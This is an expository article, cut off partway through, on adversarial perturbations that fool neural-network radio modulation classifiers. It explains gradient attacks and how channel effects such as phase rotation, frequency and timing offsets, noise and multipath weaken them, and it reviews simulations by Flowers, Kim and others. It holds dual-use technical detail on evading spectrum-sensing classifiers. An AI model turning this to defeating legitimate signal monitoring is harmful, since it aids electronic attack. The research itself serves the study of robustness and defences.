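# Adversarial perturbations sent over the air against radio modulation classifiers: what survives the channel

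## Modulation classifiers and the radio path to them

Automatic modulation classification is the task of identifying a radio signal's modulation from the received signal alone. To send information, a transmitter modulates a carrier, a wave of fixed frequency, by varying its amplitude, frequency or phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle), and a receiver turns these variations back into bits or sound. Most recent classifiers are neural networks. In 2018 two researchers showed that adding a weak, carefully computed perturbation to the signal can make such a network answer wrongly every time, but they added it to stored samples on a computer. A real attacker has to transmit the perturbation, and a transmitted signal arrives weaker, shifted in phase, delayed and sometimes spread out in time.

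### Signals as complex numbers

Digital modulations send a sequence of symbols from a fixed set. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two symbols, half a cycle apart in phase, and carries one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol. 16-QAM, a form of quadrature amplitude modulation, varies both amplitude and phase to get sixteen symbols of four bits each, but neighbouring symbols are closer together, so a receiver is more likely to mistake one for another when there is noise. The survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists frequency-shift keying in Bluetooth, phase-shift keying in wifi and satellite links, and QAM in 4G and 5G networks.

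A receiver shifts the incoming signal down from the carrier frequency and records it as a sequence of complex numbers, the IQ samples. The real part of each sample is the in-phase component I, and the imaginary part is the quadrature component Q. Together they give the signal's amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and its phase relative to the receiver's oscillator at one instant. Plotted in the complex plane, BPSK symbols form two points and 16-QAM symbols usually form a four-by-four grid. A phase shift rotates the whole plot about the origin.

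A phone knows which modulation to expect because the network's protocol prescribes it, but an outsider has to infer it from the signal. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe the typical case, in which an eavesdropper scans the spectrum, detects a transmission, isolates it in time and frequency, and classifies its modulation with no synchronisation to the sender and very little prior information. In signals intelligence, classifying the modulation is a step towards demodulating and reading the message. In dynamic spectrum access, where radios borrow frequencies that licensed users have left idle, it helps a radio recognise who is already transmitting. Huang and colleagues also list uses in electronic warfare, spectrum regulation and finding interference, for instance on the links between aircraft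 and the ground.

### What the network receives

Older classifiers either computed the likelihood of the signal under each candidate modulation, which is optimal in theory but requires heavy computation, or applied a simple decision rule to statistics chosen by an expert. A neural modulation classifier usually takes the raw IQ samples. It works on a window of fixed length, commonly 128 or 1,024 samples, and outputs one score per modulation, predicting the modulation with the highest score. A window of 128 complex samples is 256 real numbers. At eight samples per symbol, a common setting in the simulated data, it holds sixteen symbols.

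Two public datasets from the RadioML series recur throughout this literature. RML2016.10a contains 220,000 simulated windows of 128 samples, in eleven modulations, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power; ten decibels are a factor of ten in power, and three decibels are roughly a factor of two. RadioML 2018.01A contains two million windows of 1,024 samples, in 24 modulations. DeepSig, which distributes the series, describes it as a mixture of simulated signals and over-the-air recordings. The dataset goes back to *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* by O’Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), who simulated frequency errors and multipath and also took measurements with software-defined radios, which produce and process waveforms in software. DeepSig now offers its early datasets for historical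 and educational use and advises researchers to build new ones from real data.

The networks classify clean signals well but confuse some modulations. Huang and colleagues trained eight networks on RML2016.10a, with ten random seeds each, and the best average accuracy was 91.59%, from a recurrent network at an SNR of 12 dB. All eight confused 16-QAM with 64-QAM, whose constellations partly overlap. Nearly all mistook wideband FM for a form of AM, because the dataset builds both from speech and both fall silent when the speaker pauses. The survey rates the evidence for communication signals as mostly simulation with some tests over the air, so even without an attacker, researchers know how these classifiers perform mainly from synthetic data.

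### The gradient attack

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly the output for input x fits the correct label y. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes x so that the loss rises. For a small perturbation d,

L(θ, x + d, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + dᵀ∇ₓL(θ, x, y),

where the gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each of the 256 input numbers, how fast the loss grows when that number grows. Among all perturbations of a given power, the one parallel to the gradient raises this approximate loss most. The fast gradient method therefore sets

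d = α ∇ₓL(θ, x, y_true),

with α chosen to meet the power budget. That is the non-targeted form, in which any wrong answer will do. In the targeted form the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as QPSK read as BPSK, and steps down the gradient of the loss for that label: d = −α ∇ₓL(θ, x, y_target). A popular variant, the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every I and Q value moves up or down by the same amount.

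The same approximation explains why random noise does so much less harm. A random vector in 256 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and its component along the gradient is typically a sixteenth of its length. Nearly all of the noise's power therefore goes into directions that barely affect the network's output.

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, brought the method to modulation classifiers. Their target was VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers that its designers had published along with RML2016.10a. For each possible wrong label their algorithm computes the gradient direction, then halves an interval again and again to find the smallest step along it that changes the network's answer. Of all the labels it keeps the one that needs the least power. To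 express that power in radio terms they introduced two ratios:

- the perturbation-to-noise ratio, PNR, is perturbation power divided by noise power;
- the perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR, is perturbation power divided by the power of the legitimate signal.

In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) equals the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) plus the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise (PNR of 0 dB) therefore has a tenth of the signal's power. Sadeghi and Larsson found that perturbations about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification at all three SNRs they tried, and that perturbations at least an order of magnitude weaker than the noise still cut accuracy markedly.

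This first attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's parameters. The attacker also knows the exact input and adds each perturbation value to the sample it was meant for. Sadeghi and Larsson relaxed these assumptions with a universal perturbation, one waveform for all inputs. They stacked the gradient directions for a set of example signals in a matrix and took the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of what the gradients have in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, this perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy, a far larger drop than Gaussian noise of the same power caused. A universal perturbation computed on a different network did almost as well, even after a random circular shift in time. Later work has not always dropped the white-box assumption, and all the attacks in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations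 in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) rely on it.

None of this accounts for the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but in their equation the receiver gets x + d, with the perturbation d exactly as computed. Flowers and colleagues object that this implicitly assumes the attacker has broken into the receiver's signal processing. A circular shift tests whether the attack still works when d arrives early or late, but not when its phase is rotated.

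### What the air does to a perturbation

An equation with room for the channel comes from Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*. In slightly simpler notation it reads

r = Hx + Gd + n.

Here x is the transmitted signal, d the transmitted perturbation, n the receiver's noise and r the classifier's input. Each is a column vector with one complex number per sample in the window. H describes the channel from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver, and G the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Kim and colleagues assume both matrices are diagonal, so each sample is multiplied by a single complex number, whose magnitude scales the sample and whose angle rotates it. In the 2018 experiment, G is the identity matrix, which Kim and colleagues call the best case for the attacker.

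Kim and colleagues build each entry of G from a constant and three factors. One factor is path loss, the weakening of a signal with distance. Engineers usually model received power as inversely proportional to distance raised to the power γ. With γ = 2.7, the value Kim and colleagues choose for urban cellular radio, a perturbation that travels ten times as far arrives with about 1/500 of the power, a loss of 27 dB. Their formula applies the factor to the channel coefficient, which scales amplitude, so taken literally it doubles the loss to 54 dB. Another factor is shadowing, the slower, irregular weakening caused by buildings, hills and vehicles. If a lorry stops in front of the attacker's antenna, the perturbation weakens by several decibels but keeps its shape.

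Rayleigh fading occurs when many reflected copies of a signal reach the antenna from all sides and no direct path dominates. The copies add with random phases, so the channel in effect multiplies the signal by a random complex gain. The power of this gain follows an exponential distribution, so in roughly one position out of ten the perturbation arrives 10 dB or more below its average received power.

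A gain of this kind also has an angle, so it brings phase rotation, the turning of every sample by a common angle φ. This can ruin a perturbation without weakening it at all. Let the attacker compute d = αg, where g is the gradient written as complex numbers, and let the channel turn d by φ while x stays put. To first order the loss now changes by

α‖g‖² cos φ.

A phase offset of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, and an offset of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees the effect changes sign, so the perturbation raises the network's confidence in the correct answer.

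Frequency offset is the difference between the oscillator frequencies of two radios, and it makes the phase rotate steadily. In the data that Flowers and colleagues simulated, it reached 1% of the sampling rate, or 3.6 degrees per sample. Over a window of 128 samples, the perturbation d then rotates by more than a full turn, raising the loss in one stretch and lowering it in the next. The offset can be smaller in real radios. In the recordings for *The Importance of Being Earnest* (2018), which tested classifiers on real signals, the experimenters first corrected the offset between transmitter and receiver to within 100 Hz, but let an interfering radio deviate by up to 5 parts per million. At a carrier of 2.4 GHz, for example, that deviation is 12 kHz. At the recordings' 50 MHz sampling rate, the phase would then rotate by 11 degrees over 128 samples and by 88 degrees over 1,024. Such an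 offset is little more than an unknown constant rotation over the short window, but over the long one it also rotates the end of the perturbation substantially relative to its start.

Timing offset is the shift between the window the attacker used to compute d and the window the classifier cuts out. If the classifier starts four samples late, the value meant for its fifth input lands on its first. The receiver has to estimate where a transmission begins, and it may use overlapping windows or skip some, so an attacker can hardly count on the two windows matching. Flowers and colleagues measured the damage from frequency and timing errors separately.

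In multipath, echoes arrive with noticeably different delays. An echo that travels 300 metres farther arrives a microsecond later, so at a million samples per second each received value of d also contains a share of the previous one. A diagonal G cannot describe this mixing between samples. Restuccia and colleagues later used a convolution instead.

A receiver filters out frequencies outside the band of the signal it is meant to receive. Flowers and colleagues warn that a receiver's input stage could remove the high-frequency part of a perturbation. The sign method produces a lot of high-frequency content because its output jumps between two fixed levels from one sample to the next. With their simulation settings (eight samples per symbol and a roll-off factor of 0.35), the legitimate signal fills about a sixth of the sampled band. If the power of d is spread evenly over the whole band, a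 filter fitted tightly to the signal removes about five sixths of that power. The hardware adds further distortion because power amplifiers are not perfectly linear and analogue-to-digital converters round to a limited number of levels.

Noise also belongs on this list, although it acts on r and leaves d unchanged. The attacker cannot know n in advance, and if the perturbation only just pushes the input across the network's decision boundary, the noise may push it back.

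### Three places to start from

Flowers and colleagues sort attacks by where the perturbation enters. In a direct access attack the attacker adds it at the classifier's input, after the channel and after the receiver's processing:

r = Hx + n + d.

The attacker can compute d from the network's exact input, and nothing alters d afterwards. This is the worst case for a classifier. It also assumes a compromised receiver, and an attacker with that much access has simpler ways to falsify the result.

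In a same-transmitter attack, which Flowers and colleagues call self protect, the sender adds d to its own signal before transmitting:

r = H(x + d) + n.

The purpose is to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper while a friendly receiver can still decode the message. The perturbation uses part of the sender's power and disturbs the friendly receiver too, so such an attack must also be judged by the bit error rate, the fraction of transmitted bits that the friendly receiver decodes wrongly.

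In a separate-transmitter attack, another radio sends d, and the full equation r = Hx + Gd + n applies. Flowers and colleagues call this "cover" and envision one well-powered unit shielding several small, cheap transmitters, but they did not test it. In Kim and colleagues' scenario, the second radio belongs to an adversary who wants a receiver to misclassify other people's signals.

The most important difference between the two transmitted attacks is whether the signal and perturbation pass through the same channel. They do when they come from the same transmitter. If the channel H rotates the signal x by some angle, it rotates the perturbation d by the same angle, so the classifier receives the combination the attacker designed, but rotated. The attack may still fail because the attacker computed the gradient for the unrotated input, but a classifier trained on signals with arbitrary phase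 has learned to disregard much of the rotation.

When the attacker uses a separate transmitter, the angles of H and G are unrelated. The perturbation's effect depends on the difference between them, which varies with the lengths of two radio paths down to a fraction of a wavelength. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the attacker three centimetres closer to the receiver shifts the phase of d relative to x by about a quarter of a cycle. By the cosine formula, that is enough to cancel the first-order effect of a perfectly aimed perturbation. If the attacker has no idea of the relative phase, every angle is equally likely, the cosine averages to zero, and the perturbation has no first-order effect on average. The attacker can learn the channel and design d for it, which makes the attack channel-aware, or look for a perturbation that does some harm at every angle, which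 requires more power.

Synchronisation is also difficult for an attacker using a separate transmitter. To compute a perturbation for a particular stretch of signal, the attacker must know that stretch before it reaches the receiver, and must then send d so that it aligns with the stretch to within one sample. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this. A universal perturbation works without knowledge of the particular signal, and if it tolerates time shifts, it doesn't need precise timing either.

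### What it takes to measure the gap

A power ratio means little unless readers know where it was measured. With 27 dB of path loss, a perturbation sent at 27 dB above the receiver's noise arrives at the same power as the noise, so an author could correctly report a PNR of either 27 dB or 0 dB. Readers can use a ratio measured at the transmitter to work out how strong a radio the attacker needs, and one measured at the receiver to judge how sensitive the classifier is to the perturbation that reaches it. Flowers and colleagues use the inverse of the PSR, signal energy over perturbation energy, so their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB.

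Classifiers lose accuracy over the air even without an attack, so accuracy under attack should be compared with an over-the-air baseline. Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, trained a network on RadioML 2018.01A and their own signals. It reached 93.48% accuracy on the held-out test set, about 86% on recorded real signals and about 80% in live operation. They attribute the drop to multipath, Doppler shifts and frequency offsets. However, their live tests used commercial broadcasts and a home-built FM transmitter, so the mix of signals probably changed too, and the channel may not account for the full 13-point drop. Comparing accuracy in a clean simulation with accuracy under an over-the-air attack would wrongly attribute this existing loss to the attack.

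The other comparison is with noise. Any extra signal at the receiver lowers accuracy somewhat by adding power. To show that the computed shape of the perturbation matters, an experimenter repeats the run with random noise of equal power in its place, as Sadeghi and Larsson did in simulation. Over the air, the point of measurement matters here too, because the receiver's filter may remove most of d and little of the noise, leaving them with different power at the classifier even if their power was equal at the transmitter.

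A fair measurement of the simulation-to-air gap therefore takes six numbers: the clean accuracy, the accuracy under attack and the accuracy under equal-power noise, each once in simulation and once with received signals, on the same classifier at the same SNR and PNR at the receiver. The clean accuracies show how far the classifier itself suffers from the move. For the perturbation, the useful quantity is its advantage over noise,

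E = (accuracy under noise) − (accuracy under attack),

and the gap is E in simulation minus E over the air.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a simulated classifier scores 90% on clean signals, 85% under noise and 20% under attack, while the same classifier on received signals scores 80%, 60% and 45%. The drop from clean accuracy under attack halves, from 70 points to 35, but the attack's advantage over noise shrinks from 65 points to 15. Noise alone accounts for 20 of the 35 points lost over the air, so an ordinary jammer could have caused most of that loss without using a gradient.

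## Noise, frequency and timing errors at the receiver: Flowers and colleagues, 2019

In March 2019 Flowers and colleagues at Virginia Tech studied what happens to a perturbation between the sender's antenna and the classifier, a question Sadeghi and Larsson had left open. They simulated a same-transmitter attack and added noise, frequency offset and timing offset one at a time. Although they call the attack "over the air", they ran the whole experiment in software.

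### The simulated link

The attacker uses the non-targeted fast gradient sign method and knows every parameter of the network. The sender modulates random bits as BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK (eight phases, three bits per symbol) or 16-QAM, at eight samples per symbol. A program cuts the waveform into windows of the network's input length and computes a perturbation for each. It then joins the perturbations into one continuous signal, scales it and adds it to the waveform.

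The scaling is simple because the sign method moves every I and Q value by the same amount, ε. If the signal has an energy of 1 per symbol and there are s samples per symbol, then

ε = √(PSR / 2s),

with the PSR as a plain ratio. For a PSR of −10 dB and eight samples per symbol, ε is about 0.079. A tenth of the power is nearly a third of the amplitude, so a perturbation of this size is easy to see on a plot. In the BPSK example that Flowers and colleagues show, the signal lies in the I part, and the Q part contains little except the box-shaped jumps of the perturbation. They varied the PSR from −20 to 0 dB in steps of 4 dB (20 to 0 dB in their inverse notation).

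The classifier has the same layers as VT-CNN2 but longer filters. Flowers and colleagues trained it on RML2016.10a for most of the experiments. That dataset contains only small frequency offsets, so they generated a second one with offsets of up to ±1% of the sample rate. The second dataset has five modulations (the four above and 64-QAM) and comes in windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples.

The simulated channel turns and blurs the signal but does nothing else to it. Sample number k arrives as

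r_k = e^(−j2πfk) (x_k + d_k) + n_k,

where f is the frequency offset as a fraction of the sample rate and n_k is Gaussian noise.

### The best case: direct access

Flowers and colleagues first added the perturbation at the classifier's input, with no noise. At a PSR of −10 dB, the network did worse than random guessing, which is right 9% of the time with eleven modulations. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to do the same damage. Even at −30 dB, a thousandth of the signal's power, the computed perturbation did more harm than noise.

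Longer windows made the network more accurate on clean signals and easier to attack. Of three networks trained on the second dataset, the one with 512-sample windows was the most accurate until the PSR rose above −55 dB, where the perturbation has about three millionths of the signal's power. Above that level the 256-sample network did better, and above −15 dB the order reversed, so that the network with the shortest window was the most accurate. A longer window contains more of the signal but also more of the perturbation's energy.

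Flowers and colleagues measured losses at the receiver for the single-step sign method, which is far from the strongest attack available. DelVecchio's later Virginia Tech thesis, *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems* (2020), compares that method with an iterative version that takes many small steps and carries part of each step's direction over to the next. With direct access, the iterative version reached similar accuracy with about 10 dB less perturbation power, for PSRs between −15 and 0 dB. A stronger attack might therefore have more margin against the losses at the receiver, but a direct-access test can't establish that.

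### Noise

To see how noise interferes, Flowers and colleagues took one window of each modulation and measured the network's raw score for the correct modulation minus its highest raw score for any other. The network is correct when this difference is positive. They drew the noise 1,000 times at each noise level.

Without noise, the BPSK window perturbed at a PSR of −10 dB fooled the network. At an SNR of 17 dB, the network classified it correctly in at least a quarter of the draws. At an SNR of 13 dB, where the PNR is 3 dB and the noise has about half the perturbation's power, the average gap turned positive, so on average the network was correct again.

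The other three windows behaved differently. For QPSK, noise of similar strength changed the scores noticeably, but the wrong answer still scored highest. For 8PSK and 16-QAM, Flowers and colleagues did not see the effect. An earlier paper on image classifiers had concluded that adversarial inputs are generally more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, and these four windows only partly support that.

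The figure of one half comes from ratios that Flowers and colleagues state per symbol, as Es/N0 and Ej/N0. If N0 has its textbook meaning of noise power per unit of bandwidth, and the noise fills the whole sampled band, then at eight samples per symbol the raw samples contain eight times as much noise as the ratios suggest. The noise that rescued the BPSK window would then be about four times as strong as the perturbation in the raw samples. This affects any comparison with papers that compute the PNR from the power of the raw samples.

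A larger run, with 10,000 trials at each SNR, confirmed the pattern for BPSK. At a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a high SNR misclassified the signal nearly every time, while one at 10 dB was right 20% of the time, so more noise made the eavesdropper more accurate. The effect was smaller for 8PSK and absent for QPSK. Flowers and colleagues conclude that noise weakened the attack for three of the four modulations. The third, after BPSK and 8PSK, must be 16-QAM, where the evidence is weaker because the network's accuracy on clean 16-QAM also rises slightly at around 10 dB.

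Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, call Sadeghi and Larsson's attack an oracle scheme because it computes the perturbation from the received samples, which already contain noise. A real sender must choose the perturbation before the noise occurs. Hameed and colleagues use the oracle scheme only as a baseline for their own same-transmitter attack.

### Frequency offset

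For this test Flowers and colleagues used the network trained on the second dataset, with windows of 128 samples, and swept the frequency offset from −2.5% to 2.5% of the sample rate in steps of 0.1%. On clean signals the network's accuracy held up across the ±1% range of its training data. On perturbed signals, accuracy was about 10 points higher at the smallest nonzero offset, 0.1%, than at zero, at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB.

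A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate turns the phase by 0.36 degrees per sample, or 46 degrees over a window of 128 samples. At a million samples per second, this is an error of 1 kHz, less than half a millionth of a 2.4 GHz carrier. An eavesdropper who has to estimate the centre frequency of an unknown signal can easily be off by that much.

The phase also turns by more than 46 degrees over the whole signal. Flowers and colleagues join the windows into one signal before it enters the channel, and in their equation the phase keeps turning from one window to the next. The second window starts at 46 degrees, the third at 92, and after eight windows the starting phase has gone once round the circle. Even the smallest offset in the sweep therefore exposes the attack to almost every rotation, which may be why such a small error already makes a ten-point difference.

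Signal and perturbation turn together here, so the attack weakens only because the network does not respond identically to a rotated input. Write R for the rotation. The classifier receives R(x + d), and to first order the perturbation changes the loss by

⟨∇L(Rx), Rd⟩,

the inner product of the gradient at the rotated signal with the rotated perturbation. If the network gave exactly the same loss for every rotated copy of an input, its gradient would rotate with the input. Then ∇L(Rx) would equal R∇L(x), the two rotations would cancel, and the attack would work as well as before. Training on offset signals taught this network to give the right answer for rotated inputs, but that does not force its gradients to line up in the same way. The attacker computed d from ∇L(x), and at Rx the steepest direction is a somewhat different one.

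A separate transmitter would make the problem worse, because a frequency offset between the two radios would rotate d relative to x. By the cosine formula, a perturbation that started out perfectly aligned would lose about a tenth of its first-order effect in the first window, and in the third it would raise the network's confidence in the correct answer. Flowers and colleagues did not simulate this case. Bahramali and colleagues later trained perturbations over random phases to cope with it, and Sandler and colleagues connected their radios' clocks by cable.

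### Timing offset

For the timing test, Flowers and colleagues used RML2016.10a again and shifted the start of the classifier's window by 0 to 127 samples. The shift barely affected the classification of clean signals. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, half a symbol, raised accuracy under attack by 20 points. Shifts of more than eight samples, one full symbol, did not weaken the attack significantly further.

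With a timing error, the signal and the perturbation again move together, so d stays aligned with the samples for which the attacker computed it, but their position in the window changes. The convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position, and the sign of each perturbation value depends on those weights. After a shift of four samples, 124 values of d are processed with the weights for positions four samples away, and the last four values in the window come from the next perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation tolerated random shifts, so this weakness is specific to perturbations computed for one particular window.

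Flowers and colleagues consider some timing offset nearly certain in practice. For example, an eavesdropper that detects a transmission by its energy will start late if the detection threshold is high. They also suggest defending against perturbations by classifying several versions of the same signal, with different time and frequency offsets, and checking whether the labels match, as they should for a clean signal but often will not for a perturbed one. But each extra version requires another pass through the network, which reduces how much of the spectrum a small receiver can watch in real time.

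### What the sender pays

The sender wants to get a message through, so Flowers and colleagues also simulated the friendly receiver. It applies a filter matched to the transmitted pulse shape, keeps one sample per symbol and decodes the bits. The simulation gives it the exact start of each symbol, and it does not try to remove the perturbation.

With BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, the sender needs a moderate increase in power, about 2 dB or nearly 60%, to keep the bit error rate that an unperturbed signal has at an SNR of 10 dB. The extra power also reaches the eavesdropper, but for BPSK this helps the sender, since the attack works best when there is little noise. To reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero over a wider range of SNRs, the sender has to raise the PSR to −4 dB and the power by about 4 dB. With QPSK, the sender needs 4 dB more power just to get the classifier's accuracy below 20%.

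8PSK and 16-QAM fare worse because their symbols lie closer together. With 8PSK, a PSR of −8 dB or more causes bit errors even without noise, so pushing the classifier below 20% accuracy would require error-correcting codes, unless the eavesdropper's reception is already poor. With 16-QAM and no noise, the friendly receiver gets 16% of the bits wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and 25% at 0 dB, compared with 50% for random guessing. At these strengths the attack defeats its purpose because, for the same bit error rate, the classifier is less accurate on an ordinary noisy signal than on a perturbed one.

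A stronger perturbation does not necessarily hide 16-QAM better. In the one 16-QAM window that Flowers and colleagues examined, the network began to misclassify the signal once the PSR rose above −30 dB, compared with −15 dB for the BPSK window. At the highest PSRs, its scores moved back towards the QAM family, and 64-QAM scored only slightly higher than the correct answer. A weak perturbation can therefore hide 16-QAM from an eavesdropper with very clean reception, perhaps one close to the transmitter. The perturbation loses its effect as noise increases, and Flowers and colleagues suggest that the sender would then do better to lower its power or steer its beam away from the eavesdropper.

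### Effects left out of the test

The simulation contains no fading or multipath. For a same-transmitter attack, omitting flat fading, which multiplies the whole window by one random complex gain, probably matters less than omitting multipath. The gain applies equally to signal and perturbation, and the network scales every window to the same average power, so flat fading would only change the SNR and rotate the samples. Multipath would mix neighbouring samples and change the shape of x + d, and the experiment does not show how much of the attack would survive. Flowers and colleagues also modelled no filter in front of the classifier, although they warn about such filters.

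Flowers and colleagues also did not test frequency and timing offsets together, though a real eavesdropper would have both. They compared the attack with Gaussian noise of equal power only for direct access. The recoveries of 10 and 20 points are therefore changes in accuracy under attack, and these runs do not show how much of the perturbation's advantage over noise survived.

A month earlier, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, had asked whether such perturbations keep their effect when a radio transmits them. Their experiments used stored samples, although the paper's subtitle refers to the attack's "physical robustness". In their scenario, a sender disguises its BPSK signal to escape a jammer that attacks only BPSK. The jammer's choice is sensible because many packets begin with a BPSK preamble. On four modulations from the DeepSig data,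 the sign method with ε = 0.1 cut a network's accuracy from 99.9% to 48%. Training the network on perturbed examples as well raised accuracy under attack to 77%.

They focus mainly on detecting the attack, and here they did consider the channel. One of their tests uses the peak-to-average power ratio, the highest power in a window divided by the mean, which differs between modulations and shifts when someone adds a perturbation. Distance weakens the peak and the average equally, so the ratio should survive transmission if the channel only applies a single gain. Echoes add neighbouring samples together and can alter the peaks. The test also needs many windows. With 200 windows of BPSK, a standard statistical comparison separated perturbed from clean signals (p about 10⁻⁹), but with 50 windows of 16-QAM the difference was not significant (p = 0.24).

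A second test is based on how the network distributes its probabilities over the modulations. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect it to behave differently over the air, because the channel disturbs clean signals too, but they did not measure this. A conference version by Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Vanhoy (2019), *Adversarial examples in RF deep learning*, analyses both tests for different propagation channels, but that analysis concerns how well a defender can detect the perturbation, not whether it still fools the classifier.

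### Networks that generate the perturbation

The Virginia Tech group next built the sender's needs into the attack. *Adversarial RFML*, a thesis from the university, says gradient attacks have a limited advantage because the signal "quickly becomes unintelligible". In *Communications Aware Adversarial Residual Networks for over the Air Evasion Attacks* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019), the group replaced the gradient step with a second neural network, the adversarial residual network. It takes the clean signal and outputs a perturbation, which the sender adds to the signal before transmitting.

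DelVecchio gives the three quantities that training tries to keep small:

- the evasion loss, p², where p is the probability the eavesdropper's classifier assigns to the true modulation;
- the communication loss, e² + I·e, where e is the distance between the clean and the perturbed symbol, and I is 1 if the receiver would decode the wrong symbol and 0 otherwise;
- the power loss, max(0, L − Es/Ep)², which is zero as long as the signal-to-perturbation ratio Es/Ep stays above a chosen limit L.

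Training minimises a weighted sum of the three. A larger weight on the first makes the network hide the modulation more aggressively, and a larger weight on the second makes it protect the message more. A gradient attacker can tune only the size of the perturbation. The trained network also needs only one forward pass per signal, while a gradient attacker has to run a forward and backward pass through a copy of the eavesdropper's classifier for each window.

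Hameed and colleagues pursued the same compromise without a second network, by optimising each perturbation for both the eavesdropper's error and the receiver's bit error rate. They also fixed the total transmitted power, so any power used for the perturbation was taken from the signal. Their channel also contained only Gaussian noise.

The residual network's perturbations spread well outside the signal's frequency band, where a filter could remove them. DelVecchio reduced this spread by perturbing the symbols before the transmitter's pulse-shaping filter, which made evasion slightly less effective and slightly increased bit errors. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (2020) adds a loss that keeps the spectrum close to its original shape.

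DelVecchio's version, which he calls an adversarial mutation network, outputs the complete signal instead of a perturbation to add. Its training includes some of the receiver effects that had weakened the gradient attack. The SNR varies at random between 5 and 15 dB, with independent noise for the friendly receiver and the eavesdropper, and the eavesdropper's window starts up to eight samples late, so the network must produce signals that work for many noise draws and window positions. The sender also uses an error-correcting code, and DelVecchio found that including it in training lowered the friendly receiver's bit error rate with little or no loss of evasion. In one configuration, the attack worked about as well against eavesdroppers with a different architecture and different training data, whose accuracy stayed within about 1% of the original eavesdropper's.

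The training channel still has no frequency or phase offset. DelVecchio leaves both to future work, even though an offset of 0.1% was enough to weaken the simpler attack in the 2019 simulation.

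## Perturbations fitted to a known channel: Kim and colleagues, 2020–2021

In the Virginia Tech simulations, the perturbation left the sender's own antenna and crossed the same channel as the signal. In 2020, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the company Intelligent Automation studied the attack from a separate transmitter. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* reports that a perturbation computed without accounting for the attacker's channel has almost no effect at low power, but that an attacker who knows the channel can make the attack work. A longer paper by Kim and colleagues added a defence and attacks on several receivers at once. Both papers report simulations, and "over the air" in the first title refers to the channel model.

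### What the attacker knows

The target is again VT-CNN2, trained on half of RML2016.10a and tested on the other half. Most runs use signals with an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker is at ten times the reference distance from the receiver. The channel between them has a path-loss exponent of 2.7 and lognormal shadowing with a parameter of 8, presumably a spread of 8 dB. Each sample of the perturbation also gets its own Rayleigh fading gain.

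In the basic attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters, the channel gain at every sample and the exact signal that the receiver will classify. Kim and colleagues also assume that the perturbation and the signal arrive in sync. They concede that knowing the exact input is impractical, partly because of synchronisation, and drop the requirement to know it in later variants.

The attacker evaluates the gradient at the received signal, noise included, so this is an oracle scheme in Hameed and colleagues' sense. An example from the defence part of the longer paper suggests how delicate such a perturbation can be. Kim and colleagues perturbed a 64-QAM signal so that the network would classify it as 16-QAM, then tested it with twenty separate draws of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In fourteen of them, the network classified the signal as 64-QAM. O'Shea and West (2016),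 who created the dataset, scale every window to unit energy in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, so this noise has only about 1/4,000 of the signal's energy. This is a single example, and the network was trained on similar noise.

Kim and colleagues do not state whether they measure the PNR in their plots at the attacker or at the receiver. The power limit in their equations applies at the attacker's antenna. If the PNR does too, a PNR of 0 dB describes a far weaker attack than the same value in Sadeghi and Larsson's paper, because path loss weakens the perturbation before it reaches the receiver. Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, use the received PNR when they test the same attack, and take the square root of the path loss before applying it to amplitudes. Because of this ambiguity, the ranking of Kim and colleagues' attacks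 is more useful than the PNR at which any of them starts to work.

### Three ways to correct for the channel

Let a be the attacker's channel gain at one sample, which is one diagonal entry of G. Let d₀ be the perturbation, a multiple of the gradient g, that the attacker would add directly at the classifier's input. If the attacker transmits d₀ unchanged, the classifier receives a·d₀ at that sample. Because a varies between samples, the channel scales and rotates each one by a different amount.

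Channel inversion divides by the gain in advance:

d = α d₀ / a.

The attacker transmits αd, where d = d₀/a. The channel multiplies this by a, so the receiver gets αd₀, which has exactly the intended shape. The factor α is the same for all samples and keeps the total transmitted power within the limit. Where the channel has faded and a is small, d is large and uses much of that power, so α has to be smaller for the whole window.

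The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) design tolerates some distortion. It looks for the d that brings the received perturbation as close as possible to a chosen multiple of d₀:

minimise Σ |a d − γ d₀|², subject to Σ |d|² ≤ P,

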